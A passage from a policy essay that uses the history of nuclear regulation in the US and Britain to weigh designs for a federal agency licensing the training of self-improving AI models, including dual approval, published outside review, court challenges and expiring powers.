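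In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, rejects simple versions of the comparison on both sides. She disputes the common claim that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI does not. She writes that most disputes over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where that line was. Governments settled the question through negotiation, and they adopted the controls they could agree on even if others would have been more reliable. Congress will face the same kind of choice when it decides how much of a project an AI model must do before the project counts as self-improvement.

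The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) uses the Commission as a warning against any single AI agency. It compares AI to electricity, which governments regulate through separate rules for houses, toasters and other products. It argues that a Department of Electricity would have failed because it would have needed rules for everything with a battery or a wire. This objection is persuasive against one agency for every use of AI, but much weaker against an agency that approves one activity, training successor models, at a small number of companies. Product rules can deal with a bad toaster, which harms the household that owns it, but they would not cover a dangerous model that its developer never sold.

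Other federal agencies may also be useful precedents for AI. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) searched all US federal agencies for useful comparisons and scored them on criteria including expertise, risk assessment and fines against large companies. The Environmental Protection Agency scored highest, with almost twice the score of the second-place Federal Reserve. The NRC was in the 98th percentile overall but only the 48th for enforcement against powerful companies. Fines may understate the NRC's power, since it can also refuse or suspend a license. But the ranking is a reason to look at how other agencies handle uncertain risks before treating nuclear history as the main guide.

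### Keeping bomb material out of private hands

The Commission prevented private ownership of bomb material until 1964, and no private group in the United States has ever built an atomic bomb. But the material was not entirely out of private hands, since contractors' employees handled it every day and companies could later own it under license. Some companies protected it very badly, so the difficulty of making a bomb also helped keep private groups from building one.

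This record supports requiring permission from everyone who wants to hold dangerous material, but it is weaker evidence about how many agencies should have to give it. More plutonium might have got out if a second agency could have granted permission by itself, because companies could have applied to whichever agency was easier to satisfy. Requiring both agencies to agree would not have let any more out. An AI law should therefore avoid giving two agencies separate power to approve the same project, but this is no reason to reject a rule that both must agree.

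Even some people who worry about overregulation support the claim that self-improving AI is dangerous enough to need control. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, observe that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons freely. They expect a truly transformative technology with military uses to need some regulation too. Kaplan, whose company builds such systems, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight".

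But AI could need some control without every project needing a permit. Winter and Bullock oppose strict licensing for now. They want governments to spend heavily on expertise, information and flexible legal powers so they can act well if the danger becomes clear. They wrote in April 2026 that transformative AI was still only a possibility, whereas nuclear weapons unquestionably existed. Their approach would cost companies little, but it depends on officials recognizing the danger in time and then getting permission from Congress to act. They also argue that recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. If they are right, even people who want licensing should begin with this work, because an agency that could not judge an application would have to approve it blindly or delay it.

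The weakest premise is that one agency could control AI as the Commission controlled plutonium. An agency could probably supervise a few large developers with known data centers. It could not stop people from copying weights or discovering better algorithms, and it would have no authority over foreign developers. Requiring approval could still help, because delaying the most advanced projects could give researchers time to make them safer. But Congress should not expect a permit system to prevent others from getting the technology for decades.

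### Remedies and their costs

Congress could limit the agency to protecting people from dangerous AI and leave the promotion of AI to others. The Commission's history supports this remedy most strongly. Its main drawback is excessive caution, since few people would hear of a useful model that the agency blocked. Winter and Bullock suggest that overregulating nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths by leaving people to breathe pollution from other fuels. Their estimate assumes that regulation was the main obstacle to building reactors, which the NRC's record makes doubtful. But the bias toward refusal is still a reason to require the agency to explain refusals in writing, as well as approvals.

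Moving promotion of the technology to a separate agency also gives the regulator a powerful rival. ERDA, which took over that role from the AEC in 1975, started with about 30 times the NRC's budget. An AI safety agency would face military and commercial departments that want faster progress, and it might lose most arguments with them unless Congress gave it the final say.

**Published outside review.** The Fermi letter did the public little good while the Commission kept it private. A law could require an AI agency to publish its outside reviewers' conclusions, and its reasons for any disagreement, before approving a project. Publication can also improve the agency's own work. In the 1980s a public inquiry into a planned British reactor, Sizewell B, examined the nuclear inspectorate as well as the design. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, later said that having to explain the inspectorate's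 decisions had "considerably moved forward" the way it made them.

The drawbacks are delay, a greater risk of leaks and perhaps less frank advice, which was the Commission's own excuse for secrecy. METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a partial solution. METR could disclose that the company had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what is missing. But Anthropic chose what to remove, and a law could give that decision to someone with no stake in the project. Reviewers would also need access before training began, since a report that appeared after a three-month run would come too late to stop it.

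Requiring two agencies to approve a project could catch mistakes that one would miss, but how many depends on how independent their judgments are. Suppose, for illustration, that each agency would catch 70 percent of dangerous projects. If their mistakes were unrelated, only 9 percent would get past both (0.3 × 0.3), compared with 30 percent for one agency. If both relied on the same test results from the company, they would tend to miss the same projects, and the figure could stay close to 30 percent.

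Each agency might also work less carefully because it expected the other to find any problems. If each then caught only 45 percent of problems, together they would miss about 30 percent (0.55 × 0.55), which is no better than one careful agency. The agencies responsible for uranium miners did something like this when they left the problem to one another. Having two agencies would also block more safe projects. If each wrongly refused 10 percent of them at random, together they would refuse 19 percent.

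In 1959, Sir Frank Soskice, speaking for the opposition in the British Parliament, complained that a reactor owner might need two licenses, one from the Prime Minister under an older law and another from the Minister of Power. He called this an "extraordinary and cumbersome procedure" and asked what the second license would add. If two AI agencies reviewed Larkfield's project one after the other and each took 90 days, the reviews would take twice as long as training Birch. The agencies could save time by working in parallel, but each would need its own experts, who are scarce.

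Requiring a second agency's consent on only one issue would be less burdensome than full double approval. Under the British law, a reactor owner also needed approval from the ministers responsible for local government and agriculture to dispose of radioactive waste. Even the Authority, which was exempt from licensing, needed this approval. Those ministers could consider rivers and farmland without reviewing the whole reactor again. Similarly, a security agency could be required to approve how an AI developer protects its model weights, while the main agency decides everything else. Congress could reserve full double approval for the federal government's own AI projects, where the approver is most likely to face pressure from colleagues in government.

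Courts can make an agency obey the law, as the Calvert Cliffs judges did with the AEC, and companies need protection from arbitrary refusals. But judges would be better at catching a missing explanation than a bad prediction about a model. Developers can also sue more easily than the people a dangerous model might harm, so the threat of lawsuits would push the agency toward approval unless Congress gave someone the right to sue on the public's behalf.

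More lawsuits would also slow decisions. The Spectator Australia reports that many energy analysts blame centralized authority and a litigious culture for slow nuclear licensing. Congress could set short deadlines for AI cases, but judges would then have less time to understand the evidence. Congress could also delay training until a court had ruled, which would protect the public better but let opponents block safe projects just by suing.

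Congress could put an expiry date on the agency's powers, so that they lapse after a few years unless it renews them. Winter and Bullock warn that regulatory systems are hard to change once they exist, and the Restricted Data rule long outlasted the monopoly that Congress created alongside it. In 1958 Lord Wilmot, a critic of the British licensing bill, asked why Parliament should legislate long before it knew what the law ought to contain. An expiry date lets legislators act early and reconsider once they know more.

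The danger is that protection could end because Congress was busy or divided, even though the risk had grown. The law compensating uranium miners lapsed from 2024 until July 2025, and a gap that long in an AI law could cover several generations of models. Companies might also postpone their riskiest projects until just after the deadline. Congress could reduce this danger by making the agency and its basic powers permanent and letting only the technical thresholds expire. Anthropic moved from supporting a threshold of 10^26 operations to recommending one of 10^25 in less than a year, so a yearly review of the thresholds would not be too frequent.
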